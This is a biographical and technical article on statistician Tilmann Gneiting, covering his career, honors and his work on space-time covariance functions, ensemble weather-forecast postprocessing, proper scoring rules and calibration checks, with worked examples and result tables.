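# Tilmann Gneiting: career and work in statistics and forecast evaluation

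## Education, posts and honors

Tilmann Gneiting is a German statistician who studies how to make and evaluate forecasts stated as probabilities. He leads the Computational Statistics group at the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS), a private research institute, and is Professor of Computational Statistics at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Statisticians know him mainly for two 2007 papers that set out the theory of evaluating such forecasts, and for earlier work in spatial statistics, which deals with quantities measured at many places. Weather services know him for methods that correct the output of their computer models. The American Mathematical Society, in a prize citation in the Joint Mathematics Meetings' *Prizes and Awards* (2024), called this work the basis of current practice worldwide. In HITS's *The Science of Forecasting* (2013), Gneiting made the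 narrower claim that many national weather services used his method.

### Forecasts as probabilities

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for each possible outcome. For example, "40% chance of rain tomorrow" gives a 40% probability to rain and 60% to no rain. According to the prize citation, which uses the same example, a distribution over the amount of rain would be more informative. Such a distribution might give 60% to a dry day, 30% to a few millimeters and 10% to a downpour. The simpler forecast is enough for a family planning a picnic, but a city with underpasses that flood needs to know the probability of a downpour.

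Probabilities in weather forecasting usually start from an ensemble. A conventional weather model is deterministic, so one set of starting conditions produces one forecast. Because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, forecasters run the model many times with slightly different starting conditions or altered model settings, and use the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. When the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a research institute and working forecast service, interviewed Gneiting for its website, its ensemble had 50 nearly interchangeable members, plus a control run and a single higher-resolution run. If 20 of the 50 members produce rain in Heidelberg tomorrow, a first estimate of the chance of rain is 40%.

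That estimate is crude because the runs share the model's systematic errors. A model that predicts too much rain for one valley will do so in most of the 50 runs. In statistical postprocessing, forecasters fit a statistical model to past forecasts and observations, then use it to correct today's output.

The corrected forecast should be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. A single day can't show whether forecasts are calibrated, since a 40% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and sunshine.

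A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated but no help with tomorrow. So a forecast also needs sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. For rain or no rain, sharp probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. For temperature, a forecast that puts 90% of its probability between 17 and 19 degrees is sharper than one that spreads it from 12 to 24. Sharpness is not enough on its own either, since anybody can sound certain. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, a conference talk in Atlanta, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2006) combined the two in one rule: make the forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Gneiting told ECMWF that this matters because people who must decide whether a plane should fly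 in doubtful weather will decide worse if the forecast misstates how uncertain it is.

### Bayreuth, Boston and Seattle

Gneiting was born in Backnang, in southwestern Germany, and studied mathematics and geoecology at the universities of Stuttgart and Bayreuth. He spent the academic year 1991–92 at Boston University on a Fulbright scholarship and earned a master's degree in mathematics there. He returned to Bayreuth and in 1993 completed the Diplom, at the time the usual German degree before a doctorate, followed by a PhD in mathematics in 1997. His supervisor was Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician best known for robust statistics, the study of methods whose results a few bad data points cannot easily distort.

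Gneiting's 107-page thesis, *Symmetric positive definite functions with applications in spatial statistics* (1997), studied functions that can be used to model how measurements vary together across space. A model of temperature across a region, for example, needs a covariance function, which gives the strength with which values at two places vary together, usually less as the distance grows. Many plausible-looking curves can't be used because they imply a negative variance for some weighted sum of the measurements, which is impossible because a variance is an average of squares. Positive definite functions are those that never imply a negative variance.

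In 1997 Gneiting joined the statistics department of the University of Washington in Seattle as acting assistant professor. He became assistant professor in 1998, associate professor in 2003 and full professor in 2007, according to the curriculum vitae that HITS publishes. ECMWF traces his interest in ensembles and postprocessing to the early 2000s in Seattle, where he began to work on weather forecasts. He is a mathematician and wrote his thesis on covariance functions.

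In 2005, the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (IMS), an international society for statistics and probability, gave Gneiting its Richard L. Tweedie New Researcher Award. The award pays for travel, now up to $2,000, to give an invited lecture at the society's conference for new researchers. Gneiting left his chair in Seattle in 2009 but has been an affiliate professor there since 2010.

### Heidelberg and Karlsruhe

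He returned to Germany to become Professor of Mathematical Statistics at Heidelberg University, with support from the Alfried Krupp von Bohlen und Halbach Foundation. Two years later the European Research Council awarded him an Advanced Grant of 1.7 million euros. According to HITS, the grant ran from 2012 to 2018.

The project, called ScienceFore, had a theoretical and an applied part. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Gneiting proposed for the theoretical part to study how to combine several probabilistic forecasts of the same quantity and how to design performance measures that encourage truthful predictions. The main examples of such measures are proper scoring rules, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report what they believe. For the applied part, he proposed to postprocess the output of the world's leading global weather models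 and to try similar corrections on surveys of economic forecasters.

CORDIS names one problem in the weather part as the key challenge: keeping the corrected forecasts physically coherent. Suppose a statistician corrects tomorrow's temperature in London and, separately, tomorrow's temperature in Dublin. Both corrections may be excellent, and yet the link between the two cities, which often lie under the same mass of air, has gone. An airline that flies between them needs it back. Gneiting, Roman Schefzik and Thordis Thorarinsdottir offered a solution called ensemble copula coupling, which Gneiting presented in a 2015 lecture to a meeting of biostatisticians. ENAR's *2015 Keynote Speakers* (2015), the program of that meeting, sets out its four steps:

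1. Run the ensemble, with 50 members for example.
2. Correct each variable at each place on its own, which yields a forecast distribution for each.
3. Draw a sample from every one of these distributions, here 50 values.
4. Rearrange the drawn values so that they follow the rank order of the original runs.

If the seventh run was the warmest of the 50 in both London and Dublin, the highest drawn value for each city goes to the seventh member of the new ensemble. The new ensemble thus takes its values from the statistical method and keeps the weather model's pattern. The method is quick to compute but also keeps the weather model's errors in that pattern. Gneiting acknowledged in the ECMWF interview that models are imperfect in this respect too, and hoped that statistical techniques might eventually correct the relationships themselves.

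In November 2013 he moved again, a short distance, to take up a joint appointment at HITS and KIT. Klaus Tschira, a physicist who co-founded the software company SAP, had established HITS in 2010 together with the Klaus Tschira Foundation, which provides its base funding. HITS is a non-profit institute for basic research in the natural, mathematical and computer sciences, with subjects that range from molecular biology to astrophysics. Tschira wanted a statistics group because the amount of data in science was growing exponentially and making sense of it takes mathematics.

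Under the joint appointment, Gneiting is a full professor at KIT, a public university, and his research group is at HITS in Heidelberg. He teaches in Karlsruhe, where his recent courses include time series analysis and a two-semester lecture course on the theory and practice of forecasting. When he started, one other HITS researcher, the bioinformatician Alexandros Stamatakis, was also a professor at KIT.

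From 2014 to 2020 he was also a Fellow of ECMWF, which let his group obtain the center's data without going through the German Weather Service. In the interview he estimated, as an order of magnitude, that postprocessing could make a six-day forecast for a specific location about as good as an uncorrected four-day forecast. The gains were considerable for temperature, wind speed and cloud cover and smaller for precipitation, which he called "still a bit of a mystery". His doctoral student Stephan Hemri and his former postdoc Michael Scheuerer, working with ECMWF colleagues, found that the gains stayed about the same as the weather models improved, even though better models would be expected to leave less to correct.

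Gneiting became an associate editor of the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2008, a year after the Institute of Mathematical Statistics began publishing the journal. He became its editor for the physical sciences, computation, engineering and the environment in 2011, then succeeded Stephen Fienberg as Editor-in-Chief and served from 2016 to 2018.

Gneiting became Scientific Director of HITS in January 2023. The post rotates among the group leaders, according to HITS's *New Scientific Director* (2023). The institute's shareholders appoint the director, who represents HITS in scientific matters to its partners and the public. Gneiting served two years, as had his predecessor, Frauke Gräter. In January 2025 he handed over to the astroinformatics researcher Kai Polsterer, a change that HITS's *New Scientific Director* (2025) describes as planned. Gneiting had belonged to KIT's Institute of Stochastics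 since 2013, and on 1 January 2025 he moved to its then-new Institute of Statistics, according to KIT's *Willkommen an der Arbeitsgruppe Computational Statistics*. He still teaches at the Institute of Stochastics and leads his group at HITS.

### Honors

Judging by the citations for his honors, his reputation seems to have shifted. The IMS made him a Fellow in 2010 for "elegant contributions to spatial statistics" with applications in pure mathematics and the atmospheric sciences, and for his editorial work (IMS Bulletin, 2010). The citation did not mention forecasting by name, although the two papers that now account for much of his fame were already three years old.

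In 2015 the American Statistical Association (ASA) Section on Statistics and the Environment gave Gneiting its Distinguished Achievement Award, a bronze medal that three other statisticians also received that year. According to the ASA's *ENVR Awards (Distinguished Achievement Award and Early Investigator Award)*, the section created the award because good work between disciplines can go unrecognized in all of them. Gneiting's work is of this kind, as he is a mathematician who spends much of his time with meteorologists. In 2017 the ASA elected him a Fellow, its highest honorary grade of membership, for contributions to the field as a whole. He was one of 62 new Fellows and, HITS (2017) noted, one of four from outside the United States.

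Gneiting received the Ulf Grenander Prize in Stochastic Theory and Modeling in San Francisco in January 2024. According to HITS's *The foundations of the science of forecasting* (2023), the American Mathematical Society awards it every three years for seminal work on probabilistic models, statistical inference or related algorithms, especially for complex systems. The citation begins with the 2007 papers and the postprocessing of weather forecasts, then covers his earlier covariance work, in which he proved that some models used for wind-borne pollution were invalid.

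In his response, Gneiting said that theory and application influence each other. Questions from meteorologists had led him to new theory, he said, and epidemiologists and seismologists had recently begun to raise such questions too. His publications include a preregistered study of short-term COVID-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland, an evaluation, with nearly 300 coauthors, of forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths, and a 2024 paper on comparing forecasts of events scattered in space and time, such as earthquakes.

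In March 2026 HITS announced that the IMS had chosen Gneiting for the Wald Memorial Award. According to the IMS description quoted in HITS's *Tilmann Gneiting* (2026), the annual award is for people whose contributions have been "fundamental to the development of statistics or probability". The winner gives the Wald Lectures at the society's annual meeting. The 2026 meeting, held in Salzburg from 6 to 9 July, had 400 participants (IMS Bulletin, 2026). Gneiting announced two talks on joint work with members of his group, one on measuring how consistently one quantity rises with another and one on calibration, a subject he had presented at the Atlanta conference twenty years earlier.

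## Spatial models and weather forecasts: the Seattle work with Adrian Raftery

### Covariance in space and time

Gneiting's early work in Seattle continued his thesis work. Environmental scientists often have to estimate a quantity where nobody measured it, such as the ozone level between two monitors. A standard method, kriging, uses a weighted sum of the available measurements and gets the weights from a covariance function. For data in space and time, the covariance function C(h; u) gives the covariance of two measurements h apart in space and u apart in time.

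The function must be positive definite, and it is easy to break this condition by accident. Suppose that the temperatures of three towns in a row each have variance 1, that neighboring towns have covariance 0.9, and that the two end towns have covariance 0. Each value is plausible on its own, but together they imply that the first town's temperature minus the second's plus the third's has variance 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, and a variance cannot be negative.

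One safe way to get a valid function is to multiply a valid function of distance by a valid function of time. Such "separable" models are convenient but rigid, because correlation has to fall off with distance in the same proportion at every time lag. Gneiting (2001), in *Nonseparable, Stationary Covariance Functions for Space-Time Data*, a report that became a journal paper in 2002, gave a large class without this restriction:

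C(h; u) = [σ² / ψ(u²)^(d/2)] × φ(‖h‖² / ψ(u²))

Here σ² is the variance, d is the number of space dimensions and ‖h‖ is the distance. The function φ must be completely monotone, which means that it is never negative and its successive derivatives alternate in sign, so it falls ever more slowly, as φ(t) = exp(−t) does. The function ψ must be positive with a completely monotone derivative, so it rises ever more slowly or at a constant rate, as 1 + t does. As the time lag grows, ψ also grows, which lowers the covariance and stretches the scale of distance, so the distance between stations matters less. Choosing φ and ψ from a list of such functions gives a valid model, whereas an earlier method by the statisticians Cressie and Huang required a Fourier integral that can be solved in closed form only for a few functions.

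Gneiting tested the class on daily wind speeds from 11 Irish weather stations between 1961 and 1978. He included a parameter that is 0 for a separable model and 1 for the strongest interaction between space and time, and estimated it at 0.61. Winds over Ireland come mostly from the west, so the wind at Shannon correlates better with the next day's wind at Kilkenny, to its east, than with the previous day's (0.53 against 0.42). Gneiting pointed out that the models in his class cannot capture this difference because they all treat the two directions alike.

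Statisticians now call it the Gneiting class, and a software guide from Mines ParisTech, a French engineering school, covers how to simulate data from it.

In the same paper, Gneiting proved that some published models were invalid because they were not positive definite. One was a family that Cressie and Huang had proposed in 1999, which is invalid whenever it includes an interaction between space and time. His proof takes the Fourier transform in space alone. For a valid model, the transform at almost every spatial frequency is a covariance function of time, so it must be largest at time lag zero. For this family, the transform at high frequencies peaks on either side of zero.

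The other was a model that Carroll and colleagues had fitted in 1997 to ozone levels in Harris County, Texas. Other statisticians had already questioned it, and the fitted values for three of the years violated a simple necessary condition for positive definiteness. Gneiting showed that the model was not positive definite with the 1980 values either, although they met that condition. Carroll's group had wondered whether the model might still be positive definite over the distances and time lags they actually used. Gneiting answered that mathematicians had few results for such restricted cases, and that the only way to be sure was to start from a class of models known to be valid. According to the prize citation printed by the Joint Mathematics Meetings, his results led environmental researchers to revise a good deal of earlier work.

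### Two ways to correct an ensemble

The Irish wind data came from a 1989 study by Haslett and Adrian Raftery. Raftery was a statistician in Gneiting's department, and by 2003 the two were working together on weather forecasts. The US Department of Defense paid for much of the project through the Office of Naval Research. In *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting via Bayesian Model Averaging*, a 2009 talk for a visit by the National Weather Service, Raftery listed the meteorologist Cliff Mass among the collaborators.

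The university ran its own ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. It had only five members, all from the same weather model but with starting conditions from different weather centers. When the five runs disagreed more, their average tended to be further off, so the spread helped predict the size of the error. But like most ensembles, this one had too little spread for the errors it made. The group published two ways to correct this in 2005.

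In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (2005), Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues proposed using Bayesian model averaging to combine an ensemble's forecasts into one probability distribution. The method corrects each run's forecast for bias, puts a probability curve around it, and takes a weighted average of the curves, with more weight on runs that did better in a recent training period. If one run predicts 10 degrees and has weight 0.6, and another predicts 14 and has weight 0.4, the forecast distribution is 60% of a curve around 10 plus 40% of a curve around 14, and it has two peaks if the curves are narrow. The distribution is wider than the raw ensemble because it includes each run's own error as well as the disagreement among runs.

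The second method is simpler. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS*, replaced the ensemble by a single normal distribution:

N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²)

The first entry is the mean and the second is the variance. X₁ to Xₘ are the forecasts of the m runs, and S² is their variance. The numbers a and b₁ to bₘ correct the bias and weight the runs, and c and d turn the spread of the ensemble into a realistic variance. If the spread carries no information about the error, the fitted d is close to zero and the variance is close to c. This method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), adapts ordinary regression so that the variance can change from day to day.

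The group tested EMOS on 48-hour forecasts from spring 2000 and refitted it continually to the latest 40 days of data. For sea-level pressure, the mean of the EMOS distribution had a root-mean-square error 9% lower and a mean absolute error 7% lower than the ensemble after a simple bias correction. Intervals meant to contain two thirds of the outcomes contained 65.9% for pressure and 68.6% for temperature.

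EMOS sometimes narrows the forecast range. Five runs divide the possible values into six intervals. If the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of them, it lies between the lowest and highest run two thirds of the time. The EMOS interval with the same nominal probability was shorter than the range of the runs in about 28% of the pressure forecasts. In one forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia, the runs ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, and the EMOS interval was 1007.3 to 1011.9.

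The group fitted the coefficients by minimizing the mean CRPS on the training data, where statisticians would usually have maximized the likelihood. The choice barely changed the CRPS, which for pressure was 1.393 millibars, against 1.394 with maximum likelihood. It had more effect on the intervals. With maximum likelihood, the temperature intervals were 9% wider and contained 72.7% of the outcomes, well over the intended two thirds.

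The public could see the results on ProbCast, a website with real-time probabilistic forecasts for Washington State. According to HITS, Gneiting and his colleagues combined ensemble forecasts with their new statistical methods, which they trained on the past month's weather.

### Proper scoring rules

Fitting a forecast to minimize a score makes sense only if the score rewards good forecasts, and some plausible scores don't. Gneiting and Raftery set out the theory in a 2005 technical report, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which became the first of the two 2007 papers. In slides from 2004, Gneiting explained the problem as one of incentives. He imagined a company that pays him for forecasts and penalizes him by a score. If his honest assessment is a distribution G, a proper scoring rule gives him no reason to submit a different distribution F.

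Formally, let S(F, x) be the penalty when the forecast is F and the outcome is x. The rule S is proper if, for all F and G,

E[S(G, X)] ≤ E[S(F, X)] when X has distribution G.

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7 and reports p. Under the squared-error score, also called the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry. The expected penalty is therefore 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², or 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². It is lowest, at 0.21, when the forecaster honestly reports 0.7. Reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

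With absolute errors instead of squared ones, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling as p rises. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a false claim of certainty has one of 0.30, so a weather service that ranked its forecasters this way would encourage them to exaggerate.

Gneiting and Raftery's main theorem describes all proper scoring rules, apart from some irregular ones. For a yes-or-no event it is easiest to think of rewards, which are penalties with the sign reversed. Draw any convex curve G(p) over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Then pay the forecaster who reports p

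G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens, and G(p) − pG′(p) if it doesn't.

Someone who believes q but reports p expects a score of G(p) + (q − p)G′(p). This is the height at q of the tangent to G at p. A tangent never rises above a convex curve, so the forecaster can't expect to do better than G(q), the expected score for honestly reporting q. The curve G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score. Conversely, every regular proper rule comes from some convex function.

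The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the idea from McCarthy's 1956 result for finitely many outcomes, through Hendrickson and Buehler's 1971 extension, to Gneiting and Raftery's complete characterization.

For numerical outcomes, they recommended the CRPS, which other researchers had introduced in the 1970s:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{x ≤ y})² dy

F(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most y, and 1{x ≤ y} is 1 if the outcome was at most y and 0 otherwise. So the CRPS is the Brier score for the event "at most y", added up over every threshold y. Gneiting and Raftery drew attention to a second form that is often easier to compute:

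CRPS(F, x) = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. For example, suppose that a forecast gives equal probability to 10 and 14 degrees and the outcome is 10. The draws are on average 2 degrees from the outcome and 2 degrees from each other, so the CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1 degree. It would also be 1 if the outcome were 14. A forecaster who names the single value 12 gets a CRPS of 2 either way, because for a single value the CRPS is just the absolute error. This makes it possible to compare probabilistic forecasts with ordinary ones on the same scale.

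Gneiting and Raftery went back to the Seattle ensemble and 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure to see how much harm an improper score can do. The typical error was 3.30 millibars but the typical spread was only 2.13, so the spread was too small by a factor of about 1.55. They centered a normal distribution on the ensemble mean, multiplied the ensemble's standard deviation by a factor r, and found the r that was best under each score. The best r was 1.62 under the CRPS and ranged from 1.84 to 2.41 under three other proper scores. The highest value came from the logarithmic score, which penalizes a few very bad forecasts severely. Under two improper scores, the best r was 0.05 and 0.02, which would have removed almost all the uncertainty from an overconfident ensemble. Meteorologists had already used one of these two scores to assess ensembles.

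### Sharpness subject to calibration

A score can rank forecasts but doesn't show what is wrong with them. In the second 2007 paper, Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Raftery dealt with how to diagnose those faults. The usual check at the time used the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on, which makes a histogram of the PIT values flat. Forecast distributions that are too narrow produce a U-shaped histogram.

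The meteorologist Thomas Hamill had shown in 2001 that a forecaster can pass this check with forecasts that are all wrong. Gneiting and his coauthors built a simulation around his example. Each day nature draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which stands for the current state of the atmosphere. The outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters compete over 10,000 days:

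- The ideal forecaster knows μ and reports the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always reports the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but mixes the true distribution with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster knows μ but each day makes one of three mistakes at random: a mean too high by 0.5, a mean too low by 0.5, or a variance of 1.69.

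All four histograms were essentially flat. For Hamill's forecaster the three mistakes nearly cancel out. The 90% intervals don't expose anybody either, but their width and the CRPS do:

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 90% intervals | Average width | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

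Hence the rule of sharpness subject to calibration, since the usual calibration check could not tell the four apart.

The authors call their forecasters caricatures, but they found something similar with real data. They compared forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington. A naive method took the latest wind speed and added the spread of its own recent errors. A method that Gneiting had developed with other colleagues also used measurements from nearby towers and distinguished between weather regimes. Both methods had flat histograms. The second method's 90% intervals averaged 5.3 meters per second in width, against 7.5 for the naive method, and its CRPS was 0.97 against 1.20.

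Besides checking that the histogram of PIT values was flat, econometricians tested whether successive values were independent, apart from the dependence expected when forecasts more than one step ahead overlap. At Stateline this test revealed a flaw in the naive method, but it would not have helped in the simulation, where each day is independent of the last.

The rule also has a gap, which Gneiting and his coauthors acknowledged. They conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one, but this depends on how calibration is defined. They constructed forecasts with perfectly uniform PIT values that were sharper than the true distribution. Gneiting and Raftery had met a practical version of the problem in a simulated time series. Two kinds of 95% interval both contained 95% of the outcomes, and one was narrower on average, at 3.79 against 4.00. Judged by coverage and width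 alone, the narrower one looked better, but it was the worse forecast because it shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. It also did worse under a proper score for intervals, which adds a penalty for each miss to the width, at 10.64 against 9.55. The rule therefore needs a stricter notion of calibration than uniform PIT values or correct coverage, a problem Gneiting took up again in Germany.

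### Postprocessing as weather models improve

*Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts*, by Hemri, Scheuerer and their colleagues, reported steady gains from postprocessing. This was evidence against what Gneiting, speaking to ECMWF, called the natural hypothesis that improving weather models would make postprocessing unnecessary, perhaps in 20 years. He concluded that weather services could benefit from both the better model and the correction.

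A correction fitted to last year's model may not suit this year's improved one, and ECMWF's model at the time was only about a year old. The center therefore runs the current model on the weather of the past 20 or 30 years, which gives statisticians a long record of its errors.

EMOS still works well. When ECMWF tested several methods for correcting forecasts at individual stations, EMOS gave the best results for every weather variable. The center also uses the CRPS in its headline scores for ensemble forecasts of temperature and precipitation. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, report that most weather centers still postprocess their output substantially. In their test on land temperatures in 2022, EMOS reduced the CRPS of ECMWF's three-day ensemble forecasts by 14%. This is clear evidence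 that postprocessing still improves a modern physics-based ensemble. The benefit may not carry over to AI weather models, two of which outperformed the EMOS-corrected ensemble in the same test without any postprocessing.

In the interview, Gneiting had left open whether extreme weather needs special techniques, and the 2022 data suggest that it does. Between 39% and 45% of record-breaking temperatures were higher than every member of the raw ensemble, and EMOS cut this to between 9% and 16%. But EMOS also overcorrected, as heat records occurred only 72% as often as its three-day forecasts implied.

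## Checking calibration: the work with Johanna Ziegel, Alexander Jordan and others

In Germany, Gneiting returned to the question of how to tell whether, and in what sense, forecasts are calibrated, which the 2007 papers had left open. Two of his main collaborators were Johanna Ziegel, a statistician now at ETH Zurich, and Alexander Jordan, who works at HITS. Ziegel was at the University of Bern when she, Gneiting and Alexander Henzi developed a general method for producing calibrated forecast distributions. Eva-Maria Walz, of KIT and HITS, later led the work to adapt it to single-valued forecasts. Jordan, Gneiting and Timo Dimitriadis, then an economist at Heidelberg University, redesigned the standard calibration check for forecasts of yes-or-no events. Sebastian Lerch worked on forecasts of extremes as a doctoral student at HITS and KIT. Johannes Resin, who has posts at Goethe University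 Frankfurt and HITS, worked on the theory of calibration.

### Judging a single number

Many forecasts are still single numbers, and Gneiting dealt with those first. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009; journal version 2011), he argued that one can judge such a forecast properly only if the forecaster knew the error measure in advance or the client named a target, such as the mean or a quantile.

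Suppose there is a 60% chance that a river causes no damage this year and a 40% chance that it causes 10 million euros of damage. In millions of euros, the mean is 4 and the median is 0. A forecast of 4 has the lowest expected squared error, 24 compared with 40 for a forecast of 0. But a forecast of 0 has the lower expected absolute error, 4 compared with 4.8. Two forecasters with the same beliefs could therefore give different forecasts, one 4 million and the other zero.

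Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. A statistician who knew how the data were generated forecast the true mean each day, while an optimist always forecast 5 and a pessimist always 0.05. The statistician won under squared error, but the pessimist narrowly won under absolute error, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist won when the error was divided by the forecast. The pessimist also won easily under absolute percentage error, the most common measure in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cited. This measure favors low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low is never wrong by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by thousands of percent. If the statistician knew the measure in advance, she could adapt her forecasts to it. Under absolute error, for example, she would forecast the median, which cuts her error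 to 0.86.

If the client names a target instead, the error measure has to match it. Gneiting called a measure S consistent for a target T if, for every forecast distribution F and every alternative forecast x,

E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] when Y has distribution F.

Consistent scoring functions apply the idea behind proper scoring rules to single-number forecasts. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. One consistent score for the 90% quantile penalizes each unit by which the forecast is too low nine times as heavily as each unit by which it is too high.

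A target is elicitable if some error measure is strictly consistent for it, meaning that only the correct answer has the lowest expected penalty. Gneiting pointed out that conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure in finance that averages the losses in the worst cases, is not elicitable, so no error measure can fairly rank forecasts of it alone. In a 2015 article in the magazine *Risk*, Tobias Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting proposed a solution. Forecasters can report it together with value-at-risk, the quantile at which the worst cases begin, because the pair is elicitable.

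### The forecaster's dilemma

The public tends to look at forecasts only after a disaster. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, and an Italian court later sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their final appeal in 2015. After the financial crisis, newspapers celebrated economists who had predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015, final version 2017) that looking at forecasts only after disasters favors people who always predict disaster. The idea went back to a weather example that Jeff Baars had presented in Seattle at a meeting with Raftery and Cliff Mass.

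In their simulation, the outcome has mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ varies from case to case with variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports the true distribution. The unconditional forecaster always reports the long-run distribution. The extremist also knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Mean CRPS, all cases | Mean CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
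|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Very high outcomes are partly due to unpredictable chance. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's mean is on average 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. The effect disappears when the outcome is highly predictable, so it matters most in fields where outcomes are hard to predict, like seismology and macroeconomics.

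Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If only outcomes above a threshold count, the best strategy is to put all the probability above that threshold. The remedy in the last column of the table is to put the weight inside the CRPS, on the thresholds y instead of the outcomes x:

twCRPS(F, x) = ∫ w(y) (F(y) − 1{x ≤ y})² dy

Here w(y) is 1 for high thresholds and 0 for the rest. Quiet cases still count, so the extremist pays for every false alarm.

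Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters and volatility could change over time had a CRPS of 0.292 for the current quarter, against 0.330 for a simpler model in which both were fixed. In roughly the weakest tenth of quarters, the simpler model seemed slightly better, at 0.654 against 0.659. Its apparent lead in such quarters was wider for forecasts made four quarters ahead, at 0.870 against 0.970. Under the threshold-weighted score, the flexible model did better at both horizons.

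Weighted scores encourage forecasters to be honest about extremes, but they can mislead when the sample lacks extreme cases. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave such outcomes the lowest probability gets the best score, whether or not that probability was right. In simulations, one of which Jordan suggested, weighted scores did not consistently identify the better forecaster more often than ordinary scores did.

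### Reliability diagrams without arbitrary bins

For yes-or-no events, the usual check of calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots how often the event happened against the forecast probability. If nearly every forecast has a different value, analysts group the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compute a frequency for each bin. The diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan gave an example in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (2021), using 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. The diagram for the EMOS-corrected forecasts changed drastically when the number of bins went from 9 to 10 to 11.

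Their method, CORP, lets the data choose the bins. It relies on isotonic regression, which fits a curve that may never decrease, on the assumption that a higher forecast probability shouldn't go with a lower chance of the event. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, known since the 1950s, finds the curve. Take forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means that it rained:

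1. Put the outcomes in the order of the forecasts: 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. Look for a fall. There is one from the second value to the third.
3. Replace those two by their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
4. Repeat until nothing falls. Here the algorithm stops after one merger.

The final values are the recalibrated forecasts, and each run of equal values acts as a bin.

CORP also splits the mean score into three parts:

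mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

In the example, the mean squared error is 0.17 for the original forecasts and 0.10 for the recalibrated ones. It rained in 60% of cases, so a constant forecast of 0.6 would score 0.24. Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration lowers the score, 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.07. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant one, 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score, 0.24, which measures how hard the problem is. The original score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.07 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.17.

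Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that, under every proper scoring rule, the split is exact and neither miscalibration nor discrimination is ever negative. Other ways of recalibrating can break this guarantee. They applied the split to four sets of day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey from July to September 2016:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
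| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after EMOS | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model (logistic) | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

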